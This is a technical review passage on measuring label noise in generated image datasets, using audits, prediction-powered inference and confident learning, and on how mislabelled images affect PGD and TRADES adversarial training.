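A classifier trained on the labels being checked underestimates the fraction that are wrong once it has memorised them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels of which 8 to 58 per cent were wrong. After the networks had fitted those labels, estimates based on their predictions or internal features put the fraction at only 0 to 6 per cent.

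### Why test accuracy does not supply e

The calculation for Peng and Jin's generators took e from the classifier's accuracy on real test images. This is only safe if generated images are similar enough to real ones, but other networks can easily tell the two apart. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether an image was real or came from a diffusion model. Most of them were right more than 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 with EDM, the three architectures they tried reached 89.4, 96.3 and 98.4 per cent. As a control, they trained the same architectures to separate two batches from the same generator, and the accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

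This rules out a general guarantee about e. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of images, and it limits how much a classifier's error rate can change from one distribution to the other. If a network separates equal numbers of real and generated images with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, which here is 0.97. The resulting guarantee would allow the error rate to change by at least 97 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

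That doesn't mean e changes much. The networks may have used fine texture that has nothing to do with whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. For one ImageNet generator, You and colleagues found that networks struggled when they had only the coarsest structure of the image, and did well with finer detail. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) offers some evidence that error rates carry over from real images to generated ones. It compared many CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy on real test images with their accuracy on images from a class-conditional GAN, counting the requested class as correct. Assuming the two accuracies were equal explained 80 per cent of the variation between classifiers. But accuracy on the GAN's images is 1 − d, not 1 − e, so it mixes errors by the classifier with errors by the generator.

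e can also rise sharply while the labels stay correct. In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) replaced some of the pixels in real CIFAR-10 images with black or white dots. As the share of replaced pixels rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the classifier's agreement with the original labels fell from 82 to 15 per cent. A noise estimate that attributed every disagreement to wrong labels would have risen from 18 to 85 per cent.

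Handwritten digits show the opposite problem. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a class-conditional diffusion model on MNIST and found that a classifier assigned the requested class to 99.5 per cent of the generated digits but was only 99.02 per cent accurate on real test digits. With a disagreement rate d of 0.5 per cent and a classifier error rate e of 0.98 per cent, the bound would give a noise rate of at least 0.48 per cent. A simpler explanation is that the generated digits were more typical than the test digits and so easier to classify. In that case e was below 0.98 per cent on the generated digits, and the noise rate could be close to zero.

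The only direct way to measure e is to have people determine the true class of a sample of generated images and count the wrong labels, without using the classifier.

### Published measures of label fidelity

Researchers have long evaluated generators with two accuracies that depend on the labels. The first, which Shmelkov and colleagues call GAN-test, is how often a classifier trained on real images assigns the requested class to generated ones. GAN-test therefore equals 1 − d, and Peng and Jin's agreement figures are the same measure.

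The second reverses the roles by training a classifier on generated images, with their requested classes as labels, and testing it on real images. Shmelkov and colleagues call this GAN-train. The usual name today is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS), which Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) use in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every training image with a generated image of the same class, so the new set kept the original's size and class balance.

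The table gives both measures, in per cent, for several generators. The last column is the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on real images.

| Dataset | Generator | GAN-test | GAN-train or CAS | Real data only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SNGAN (a GAN) | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 | Shmelkov and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGAN | 87.3 | 82.2 | 92.8 | Shmelkov and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | DCGAN (an older GAN) | 58.2 | 65.0 | 92.8 | Shmelkov and colleagues |
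| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | – | 71.9 | 92.6 | Ravuri and Vinyals |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | – | 77.7 | – | Na and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM, small version | 94.1 | – | 95.3 | Peng and Jin |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGAN | 59.4 | 45.0 | 69.4 | Shmelkov and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM | – | 39.5 | – | Na and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM, small version | 65.2 | – | 79.0 | Peng and Jin |
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | – | 42.7 | 73.1 | Ravuri and Vinyals |
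| ImageNet | VQ-VAE-2 (not a GAN) | – | 54.8 | 73.1 | Ravuri and Vinyals |

GAN-test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3 per cent with SNGAN in 2018 to 94.1 per cent with EDM, partly because the classifier was better. Both scores are slightly below the classifier's accuracy on real images, by 5.5 points for SNGAN and 1.2 for EDM.

CAS falls when labels are wrong, but it also falls when the images have other faults. Na and colleagues held the generator design and the scoring fixed and changed only the training labels. When 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, CAS fell from 77.7 to 66.8 per cent. Ravuri and Vinyals lowered CAS without changing any labels. They restricted the random inputs of BigGAN-deep to a narrow central range, which makes its images look better but more alike. With the narrowest range, CAS was 5.1 per cent because the images were too similar to teach a classifier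 what real photographs look like, not because 95 per cent of them had the wrong label.

A high CAS doesn't prove that the labels are right either. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could mix realistic images with junk unlike any photograph and still get a perfect score, because the junk need not affect how the classifier treats real images. Random label errors can also go unnoticed, since a classifier often learns the label that most similar images have.

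Scores from different papers are hard to compare. EDM's CAS of 77.7 per cent is below SNGAN's 82.2, although EDM has a far better FID (1.92 against 11.8). This is probably because the researchers trained their scoring classifiers differently. Ravuri and Vinyals scored a GAN that takes the class as input in the same way as SNGAN, and got 76.4 per cent.

CAS is more useful for finding the classes in which a generator fails. For BigGAN-deep, the classifier trained on generated images misclassified every real test image in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. Someone with limited time to inspect images could start with classes like these.

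Even when a generator can compute the probability of an image, a mislabelled image doesn't stand out as improbable. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a type of generator that computes such probabilities exactly. The correct label made an image more probable, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between images. To be 99.999 per cent sure of one class out of ten, a model needs the image to be about a million times as probable under that class as under any other. That is a difference of 6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the logarithm for a whole image runs into the thousands. Comparing the ten classes for one image still works, but this turns the generator into a classifier, and the paper's best one reached only 84.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

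### Auditing a random sample

A human audit estimates the noise rate without any assumption about a classifier. Draw 1,000 images at random from the finished training set, after any selection, and have people decide what each one shows. Suppose they find 20 wrong labels. The estimate is 2 per cent, and its uncertainty follows from the binomial distribution. The interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 runs from η_L to η_U, where

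$$P(X\ge 20\mid \eta_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 20\mid \eta_U)=0.025$$

and X is the number of wrong labels in a random sample of 1,000. If the noise rate were below η_L, finding 20 or more would be a surprise, and if it were above η_U, finding 20 or fewer would be. Solving the two equations gives about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. In a set of 50 million images, that means between 600,000 and about 1.5 million wrong labels.

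If the annotators find no wrong labels at all, the noise rate could still be above zero. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

$$(1-\eta)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta\approx 0.3\%$$

For other sample sizes n, the bound is close to 3/n. Showing that the noise rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 images with no errors. The size of the full set hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 images is about as informative for a set of 300 million as for a set of one million.

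**Sampling by class.** An auditor can also draw a fixed number of images from each assigned class, say 100 from each of ten. With W_c for the share of the set that carries label c, and p_c for the share of wrong labels found in the sample from that class, the overall estimate is

$$\hat\eta=\sum_c W_c\,p_c$$

Sampling equally from each class improves the overall estimate very little. Suppose that 8 per cent of the "cat" and "dog" labels are wrong and 0.5 per cent of the labels in each of the other eight classes are wrong, for an overall rate of 2 per cent. The standard error is 0.43 points with 100 images per class, compared with 0.44 for a simple random sample of the same total size. It falls to 0.35 if the auditor takes about 245 images each from "cat" and "dog" and 64 from each of the other classes, but this requires knowing in advance which classes have more wrong labels.

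The audit is mainly useful for showing where the errors are. If annotators record the class they see rather than just "right" or "wrong", the images sampled from the label "cat" give an estimate of one row of the matrix S, which lists the share of each true class among images with that label. Each row is only a rough estimate, because a class with no errors in 100 sampled images could still have a noise rate of 3 per cent.

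**Annotator error.** People mislabel these images too. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. When Li and colleagues drew one at random for each image, 5.1 per cent of the drawn labels differed from the official ones. An annotator with that error rate would mark about 5 per cent of the labels in a perfectly labelled set as wrong.

If we know how often the annotators go wrong, we can correct for it. Let α be the probability that they reject a correct label and β the probability that they accept a wrong one. The share of labels they reject is then r = η(1 − β) + (1 − η)α, and solving for the noise rate gives

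$$\eta=\frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With r = 7 per cent, α = 5.1 per cent and β = 10 per cent, it gives a noise rate of 2.2 per cent. The result is very sensitive to α. If α were 4 per cent, the estimate would be 3.5 per cent.

So α has to be estimated from the same annotators. Li and colleagues report that a single annotator's labels in CIFAR-10N, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10, are wrong 17.2 per cent of the time, more than three times the rate in CIFAR-10H. An auditor can measure both α and β by mixing in images whose true class is known, some with the right label and some with a wrong one. Ideally these should be generated images, because annotators may find generated images harder than photographs.

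Using several annotators per image reduces α, but the reduction is limited because annotators evidently tend to mislabel the same hard images. In CIFAR-10N, the majority label of three annotators was wrong for 9.0 per cent of the images. If each annotator had a 17.2 per cent error rate and erred independently, two or more would be wrong on at most 7.9 per cent.

**Undecidable images.** Some generated images have no clear class, so an auditor who must answer "right" or "wrong" will be guessing. *CNS-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that tests classifiers on generated images, gives annotators three options: "class" for images that clearly show the class, "not class" for those that clearly don't, and "partly class" for those where annotators recognise parts of the class but aren't sure.

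Counting the unclear images separately lets readers decide how to treat them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 audited images are clearly mislabelled and another 30 are unclear. The noise rate is about 2 per cent if the unclear images don't count as errors and 5 per cent if they do. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 1.2 to 6.5 per cent. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error but not the three-point gap between the two definitions.

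### Combining an audit with classifier flags

Classifier flags cover the whole set but are often wrong, and an audit is accurate but small. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the audit to correct the flags. Flag every image whose assigned label differs from the classifier's prediction. Let f_N be the share flagged in the whole set, f_n the share flagged in the audited sample, and h_n the share of audited images whose labels the annotators found to be wrong. The estimate is

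$$\hat\eta=h_n+\lambda\,(f_N-f_n)$$

In the original method, λ is 1. The estimate is then the flag rate for the whole set, corrected by the difference between the audited rate of wrong labels and the flag rate in the sample. It needs no assumption about e, and inaccurate flags only make it less precise.

Suppose the classifier flags 4 per cent of 50 million images. In an audit of 1,000 images, annotators find that 15 of the 38 flagged images are mislabelled, as are 5 of the unflagged ones. The estimate is 2.0 + (4.0 − 3.8) = 2.2 per cent. Its standard error is 0.53 points, larger than the 0.44 from the audit alone, because the flags were wrong for 28 images (23 false alarms and 5 misses), more than the 20 that were mislabelled. When the noise rate is this low, the original method helps only if the classifier is very accurate.

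A later version, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the best λ is about 0.39, the estimate is 2.1 per cent, and the standard error is 0.37 percentage points. An audit without flags would need about 1,400 images to be as precise.

Using the flags to choose which images to audit is better still. If annotators check 220 flagged and 780 unflagged images, and weight the two groups by their shares of the whole set, the standard error falls to about 0.28 points, as good as a random audit of 2,500 images. Most of the audited images are unflagged because unflagged images make up 96 per cent of the set, so even a small error rate among them adds up to many wrong labels. In this example, auditing only the flagged images would miss a quarter of the wrong labels.

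### Estimates without human checking

Confident learning estimates the noise rate from a classifier's probabilities alone. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set it out in *Confident Learning* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict class probabilities, so that no image gets its prediction from a network that has seen its label.
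2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over all images labelled j. This average is the threshold for class j.
3. Count an image labelled i as truly belonging to j if its probability for j reaches the threshold for j. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. Leave out images that reach none.
4. Enter the counts in a table with assigned labels as rows and estimated true classes as columns. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the number of images with that label.
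5. The share of the total that lies off the diagonal is the estimated noise rate, and the images counted there are the suspected errors.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "cat", and step 3 counts 760 of them as cats, 40 as dogs and none as anything else. Rescaling these counts to total 1,000 gives 950 cats and 50 dogs, a noise rate of 5 per cent for that label. The separate thresholds matter because networks are more confident about some classes than others. With a single threshold, a class that the network finds hard would seem to have more errors than it does.

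The method assumes that label errors depend only on the true class, and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough to put each image on the right side of the thresholds. Generated data can easily violate both assumptions. If every cat seen from behind is labeled "dog", the classifiers in step 1 will learn to predict "dog" for such cats, and the method will miss the error. Pseudo-labels are especially prone to this problem because they come from a network, and a similar network trained on them can learn to reproduce the mistakes along with the correct labels.

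Li and colleagues' method works on a network that has already memorised its labels. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the network's weights, which shows how the image and its label would change each weight. Memorising a wrong label makes this gradient small but leaves much of its pattern intact, so they keep only the relative sizes. They then compare the pattern with the average for each class, relabel the image as the closest other class, and compute the gradient again. If the pattern now fits the new class better than it fitted the old one, they flag the image. The share of flagged images is the estimate, and it equals

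$$\text{estimate}=\eta\times\frac{\text{share of wrong labels flagged}}{\text{share of flags that are correct}}$$

On CIFAR-10 the estimates were 54 to 96 per cent of the true noise rate, and at least 93 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, where 40.2 per cent are wrong, one architecture flagged 72 per cent of the errors, and 97 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong, which implies an estimate of about 30 per cent. Confident learning separated right from wrong labels about equally well in the same tests, but needed four extra rounds of training and about 100 times as much computation. The paper is preliminary, and the image tests used photographs. The lowest noise rate with human labels was 5.1 per cent, so the tests are weak evidence about a generated set in which perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the labels are wrong.

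### Measured noise rates

The best-known figures for the original datasets come from confident learning followed by human review. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged 275 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and reviewers confirmed 54 errors, or 0.54 per cent of the test set. For CIFAR-100, reviewers confirmed 585 of 2,235 flagged images, or 5.85 per cent of the test set. These rates are minimums by the reviewers' standard, since nobody reviewed the unflagged images. Estimates made without review can be far off, since reviewers confirmed only about one flag in five on CIFAR-10 and one in four on CIFAR-100.

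An earlier study, *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019), found far fewer errors. It reviewed the most suspicious 0.3 per cent of the CIFAR-100 training set, about 150 images, and identified only seven whose labels didn't match their content. The difference arises partly because it reviewed fewer images and probably also because it defined errors more strictly. Estimates for ImageNet also differ, probably for similar reasons. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) showed each of 10,000 images to several annotators, and for 150 (1.5 per cent), no annotator thought the labelled object was in the picture. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller counted an image as an error if most reviewers rejected its label, and they put the rate at 5.83 per cent or more.

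If the CIFAR training labels are about as accurate as the test labels, a class-conditional generator that copied its training data perfectly would have a noise rate of at least about 0.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on CIFAR-100. An imperfect generator would add its own mistakes to these.

A search found no published human audit of the generated sets used in adversarial training, though one may exist. For Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set, the nearest substitute is the labelling classifier's error rate of 4.3 per cent on real test images. There is no such figure for Wang and colleagues' 50 million images. The range of 1.2 to 10.6 per cent for Peng and Jin's images applies to a smaller generator and depends on an untested assumption about e. An audit of 1,000 images would probably give a much narrower range. If three annotators each spent ten seconds on every image, it would take a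 little over eight hours of work in total.

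## What a wrong label does during adversarial training

The harm from a given noise rate depends on whether the classifier fits each wrong label only at that image, fits it across the whole perturbation ball, or doesn't fit it at all. A one-dimensional example shows how much the harm differs between these cases.

### One wrong label on a line

Suppose the inputs of class 0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of class 1 are far away. One training point at 0.5 is wrongly labeled 1, and the attacker can move any input by up to ε = 0.2.

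| How the classifier treats the point | Region it assigns to class 1 | Class 0 inputs it gets wrong | Class 0 inputs wrong or open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only the point | A sliver at 0.5 | Almost none | 40% (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Fits the whole ball | 0.3 to 0.7 | 40% | 80% (0.1 to 0.9) |
| Ignores it | None | None | None |

Ordinary training requires only the first outcome, which hardly affects clean accuracy. Adversarial training requires the second, because its loss covers the whole ball. If adversarial training achieves it, the wrong label lowers accuracy under attack by twice as much as it does in ordinary training, and lowers clean accuracy a lot too.

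Correctly labelled neighbours usually prevent the classifier from fitting the wrong label throughout its ball without misclassifying part of theirs. A correct training point at 0.8 has a ball from 0.6 to 1.0, which overlaps the wrong ball between 0.6 and 0.7, and no classifier can give both labels there. Every correct point closer than 2ε = 0.4 to the wrong one creates the same conflict, so the classifier can fit all the balls only if no correct point lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With five correct points placed at random, the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. With many neighbours, fitting the wrong ball means failing to fit many correct ones, so ignoring the wrong label gives the lowest average loss.

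Images are much less crowded than points on a line. Two CIFAR-10 balls overlap only if none of the 3,072 colour values differs by more than 16/255, which must be rare even for two pictures of cats. The best evidence comes from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, in which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A network trained with TRADES still reached 99.55 per cent accuracy on those labels under a PGD attack, which would be impossible if many balls with different labels overlapped. A set of 50 million images is more crowded, but perhaps not by much. If images varied in 30 independent ways, having a thousand times as many would bring nearest neighbours only about a fifth closer.

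A network can usually fit the wrong label throughout the ball of perturbed inputs around a mislabeled image without contradicting the other training labels. Whether it does so depends on how training proceeds.

### A mislabelled image in PGD training

Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", and a half-trained network gives it probabilities of 90 per cent for cat, 8 for dog and 2 for truck. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. PGD searches the ball for a point with a higher loss, where "dog" is even less probable. The easiest way to raise the loss is often to make the picture look more like a cat to the network. If this lowers the probability of "dog" to 1 per cent, the loss rises to about 4.6. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies this unusually cat-like picture as a dog.

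The mislabelled image also wastes the attack, because PGD tends to find a version of the cat that the network already classifies correctly. With the right label, PGD would have found a version that the network nearly misclassifies, and training on it would have made the network more robust.

It might seem that wrong labels gain influence because the attack raises their loss, but correct labels can gain far more. Cross-entropy pulls the network's score for the assigned class upwards with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives that class. Here is the pull for the mislabelled cat and for a correctly labelled one, supposing that the attack lowers the second cat's probability from 90 to 40 per cent:

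| | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| One mislabelled cat | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| One correctly labelled cat | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Nine correctly labelled cats | 0.90 | 5.40 |

When one label in ten is wrong, the wrong labels together pull about as hard as the correct ones in ordinary training, and the network starts to memorise them. In PGD training, the correct labels together still pull more than five times as hard as the wrong ones. These comparisons use made-up probabilities, and the effect on the weights also depends on the images. But a label's pull cannot exceed 1 whatever the probabilities are, and a wrong label's pull is close to 1 before the attack begins.

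*Combining adversaries with antiadversaries in training* conjectures that adversarially perturbed versions of mislabelled images may harm the model, and proposes perturbing these images to lower the loss instead of raising it. A cat labelled "dog" would then look more like a dog to the network and have less effect on the weights. The method requires some idea of which labels are wrong. In PGD training, the label guides both the attack and the weight update. *NoiLin* injects wrong labels into each step separately, in search of randomness that improves adversarial training.

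### The same image in TRADES

TRADES uses the label "dog" only in the cross-entropy term, where it pulls with a strength of 0.92, as in ordinary training. The second term uses no label. As long as the network still recognises the cat, this term trains it to recognise the cat throughout the ball, so even a mislabelled image can make the network more robust.

Once the network has memorised "dog", the same term spreads "dog" across the ball. But it also makes the label harder to memorise. If the network raises the probability of "dog" from 8 to 95 per cent on the unaltered picture, with 4 per cent left for cat and 1 for truck, the first term falls from 2.5 to 0.05. If the ball still contains a point with the old probabilities, the divergence between the two outputs is about 2.2, and with β = 6, the value that Dong and colleagues used, the second term is about 13. Fitting the label on the unaltered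 picture alone therefore increases the total loss. To lower the loss, the network has to change its output across nearly the whole ball.

In the example on the line, the sliver adds more to the TRADES loss than it removes, so the two stable outcomes are that the model ignores the point or fits the entire ball around it.

### The cost of memorised labels

A network that memorises random errors can keep a high clean accuracy, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that it need not be benign under attack. Cover part of the input space with k balls of radius ε/2, each containing inputs of only one class. Let c₁ be the probability that an input falls in one of them, and let each ball have a probability of at least c₂/k. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number m of training points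 satisfies

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can defeat every classifier that fits all the labels on at least a share c₁ of inputs. With that many points, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one, and everything else in the ball is within ε of it.

Five intervals of width 0.2 cover class 0 in the example on the line. With 1 per cent of the labels wrong and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,300 training points, of which about 23 are mislabelled. A classifier could fit those 23 points by assigning the wrong label only in a tiny interval around each. It would be right on almost every unaltered input, but an attacker could alter any of those inputs so that the classifier gets it wrong.

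To test the idea, Sanyal and colleagues took one "0" and one "1" from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples from them by adding random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the examples were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. With strong pixel noise, it memorised them all, and over a range of noise rates its clean error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose considerably. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training points in the network's internal features, as the proof suggests. On the full MNIST set, the error under attack also rose much faster with label noise than the clean error did.

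The theorem assumes that a modest number of single-class balls covers much of the data, which nobody has shown for photographs. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. If N balls of radius ε/2 cover a region that contains a share μ of the inputs, then

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

training points guarantee an error under attack of at least μ/4 for any classifier that fits every label. The price is an enormous N. By their own rough calculation, the guarantee for MNIST with ε = 0.2 would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, but the damage already appears with 50,000.

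A cleverer proof would not close this gap without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal show that some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy points and still be almost completely robust, because the points are so far apart. The result holds in the limit of large d, but for scale, 1.01³⁰⁷² is about 19 trillion. So wrong labels don't force a classifier to be fragile at realistic sample sizes, and much of the fragility must come from how real networks fit them.

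For example, suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the classifier fits each wrong point with a T-shaped region whose foot touches the line there. The neighbours on the line keep their correct class, but the wide bar of the T lies just above them, so a small upward push can change their class. With slivers instead of Ts, Paleka and Sanyal show that the share of inputs at risk is at most 2mηε, which for a single wrong label and ε = 0.2 is the 40 per cent of the first example. With Ts, one label can put far more inputs at risk. They offer the T-shapes as an illustration, not an exact account, but they also report experiments in which neural networks behave similarly.

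The harm also depends on which images are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks until they fitted all the majority-vote labels in CIFAR-10N, about 9 per cent of which are wrong, and in its CIFAR-100 counterpart, where about 40 per cent are. They then did the same with uniform noise at equal rates. Uniform noise reduced robustness to attack more on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. They suggest that this is because people mislabel odd images, which have few test images nearby that the wrong label could make vulnerable. Consistent with this, the mislabelled images scored higher on a measure of how much a network must memorise an image to classify it correctly.

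A wrong label in generated data could do more or less harm depending on the image. On an odd image, such as a half-cat, half-dog, it should expose few inputs to attack. But a generator asked for a cat can instead produce a typical dog, which puts a wrong label among many similar images. Such errors are closer to uniform label noise, which can be nearly as harmful as deliberate mislabeling. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, with twice the perturbation and somewhat more data, uniform noise exposes at least half as many inputs as the worst choice of images to mislabel.

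Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same conflict in linear models with more parameters than training examples. The model with the smallest weights that fit the noisy data is vulnerable to attack, even when its ordinary error is low and the true function is robust. Penalising large weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because under some conditions no penalty strength makes both ordinary and adversarial error small.

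### Memorisation under adversarial training

All these results concern classifiers that fit their wrong labels, but adversarially trained networks often fail to fit them. When Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST, ordinary training fitted every label. After adversarial training with ε = 0.3, the network did not fit 997 of the training labels, and 994 of those were random.

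This separation is clean, but it covers only a small part of the noise. If the experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, 9,000 received a random label. About one in ten of those labels would match the true digit by chance, leaving about 8,100 wrong. In that case, the network must have fitted about seven-eighths of the wrong labels.

Adversarial training also leaves some correct labels unfitted. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on the training images and 95.25 per cent on the test images. Adversarial training with perturbations limited to a Euclidean size of 1.0 lowered these to 86.03 and 81.62 per cent. Many of the unfitted images were rare but correctly labelled, such as an unusual kind of cat, and the network then failed on similar test images. Leaving the wrong label unfitted did no harm in the line example, but a network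 that leaves every unusual-looking example unfitted also fails to learn these rare, correct ones.

Dong and colleagues tested the extreme case of completely random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES fitted nearly all of the training set. The two methods perform about equally well on true labels. The table gives the accuracy of TRADES in per cent. "Regularised" means random cropping and flipping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

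| Training labels | Regularised | Training, unaltered | Training, under attack | Test, unaltered | Test, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.73 | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 |
| True | Yes | 99.50 | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 |
| Random | No | 99.80 | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 |
| Random | Yes | 99.25 | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 |

Dong and colleagues' conclusion that regularisation has no significant effect on memorisation is fair for unaltered images. Under attack, however, regularisation lowered accuracy on random labels by 30 points, compared with about 2 points for true labels. With the usual cropping and flipping, TRADES still memorises wrong labels for the training images themselves, but it is less successful at predicting those labels throughout the perturbation ball around each image.

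The failure of PGD training wasn't due to a lack of capacity. Networks as large as a WRN-70-16 failed too, as did other optimisers, learning rates and a weaker attack. Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. They compare the gradient of the adversarial loss J at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with that of the ordinary loss L:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

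K measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Even a slight change to the weights can make the worst point in the ball jump elsewhere, and the extra term 2εK accounts for the resulting jump in the gradient. TRADES avoids much of this because its clean term lets the network memorise the unaltered images first. In the first 25 epochs, accuracy rose on those images but not yet under attack.

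The inequality only limits how large a jump can be, and it applies equally to true labels, on which PGD training converges. An experiment by Dong and colleagues makes the explanation more convincing. They started with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced it with the PGD loss, and the network then did fit random labels. Using the PGD loss from the start also worked at ε = 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

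Training sets with partly random labels are closer to real ones. With 80 per cent noise, PGD training again failed to converge. At lower rates, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the noisy training set, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew with the noise rate. Both methods can therefore memorise wrong labels if training goes on long enough.

### Resistance and failure

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, are the most optimistic about the effect of wrong labels. They compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing 20 or 40 per cent of the labels at random. They also tested a 40 per cent noise rate with errors between adjacent classes. In ordinary training on randomly flipped labels, accuracy on the mislabelled images matched accuracy on the correctly labelled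 ones by epoch 100, so the network had memorised the errors. In adversarial training, a large gap remained. Clean test accuracy rose and then fell in ordinary training, but fell little or not at all in adversarial training. On MNIST the result was close to training without noise, but on CIFAR-10 some harm remained.

They attribute the resistance to smoothing. Perturbed versions of the many correctly labelled images surround a mislabelled one, which makes it hard for the network to keep a small region of the wrong class there. In a two-dimensional toy problem, such regions shrank as the attack went from one PGD step to four, and disappeared at four. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 points around each mislabelled image and found that the predictions of adversarially trained networks were much less certain there. A mislabelled image without a surrounding region of its labelled class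 is easy to attack, so the number of PGD steps needed to change an image's predicted class can help to find suspect labels.

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that errors in generated labels made adversarial training on videos ineffective. Their detector has to find the abnormal frames in a surveillance video, such as those showing an accident, but the training videos are only labeled as normal or abnormal as a whole. They first trained a model on these labels and used it to generate a pseudo-label for every 16-frame chunk of the abnormal videos. Then they trained adversarially on the chunks, with PGD and ε = 0.5/255. To remedy the errors in the pseudo-labels, they added synthetic anomalies with known labels, made by distorting a moving region of a normal video.

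They report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal frame above a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and an attack can push the figure below that by reversing the order. These are the results within abnormal test videos, first without and then with a PGD attack:

| Source of anomaly labels | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.6 / 7.1 | 60.7 / 15.4 | 60.9 / 21.7 |
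| Synthetic anomalies only | 53.7 / 18.7 | 59.9 / 39.4 | 62.0 / 49.7 |
| Both | 50.9 / 30.0 | 60.1 / 53.4 | 64.4 / 60.2 |

Detectors trained with pseudo-labels alone did about as well as the others on unaltered videos but collapsed under attack. This suggests that adversarial training amplified the label errors, but the experiment can't establish it, because there was no run on the same real anomalies with correct labels, and the synthetic anomalies add new data as well as correct labels. The pseudo-labels also helped when combined with synthetic anomalies: detectors trained on both were the most robust on all three datasets. Nafez and colleagues support their view of noisy pseudo-labels by citing *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), which is about correct labels that become wrong when the attack alters the image. The next section covers that separate problem.

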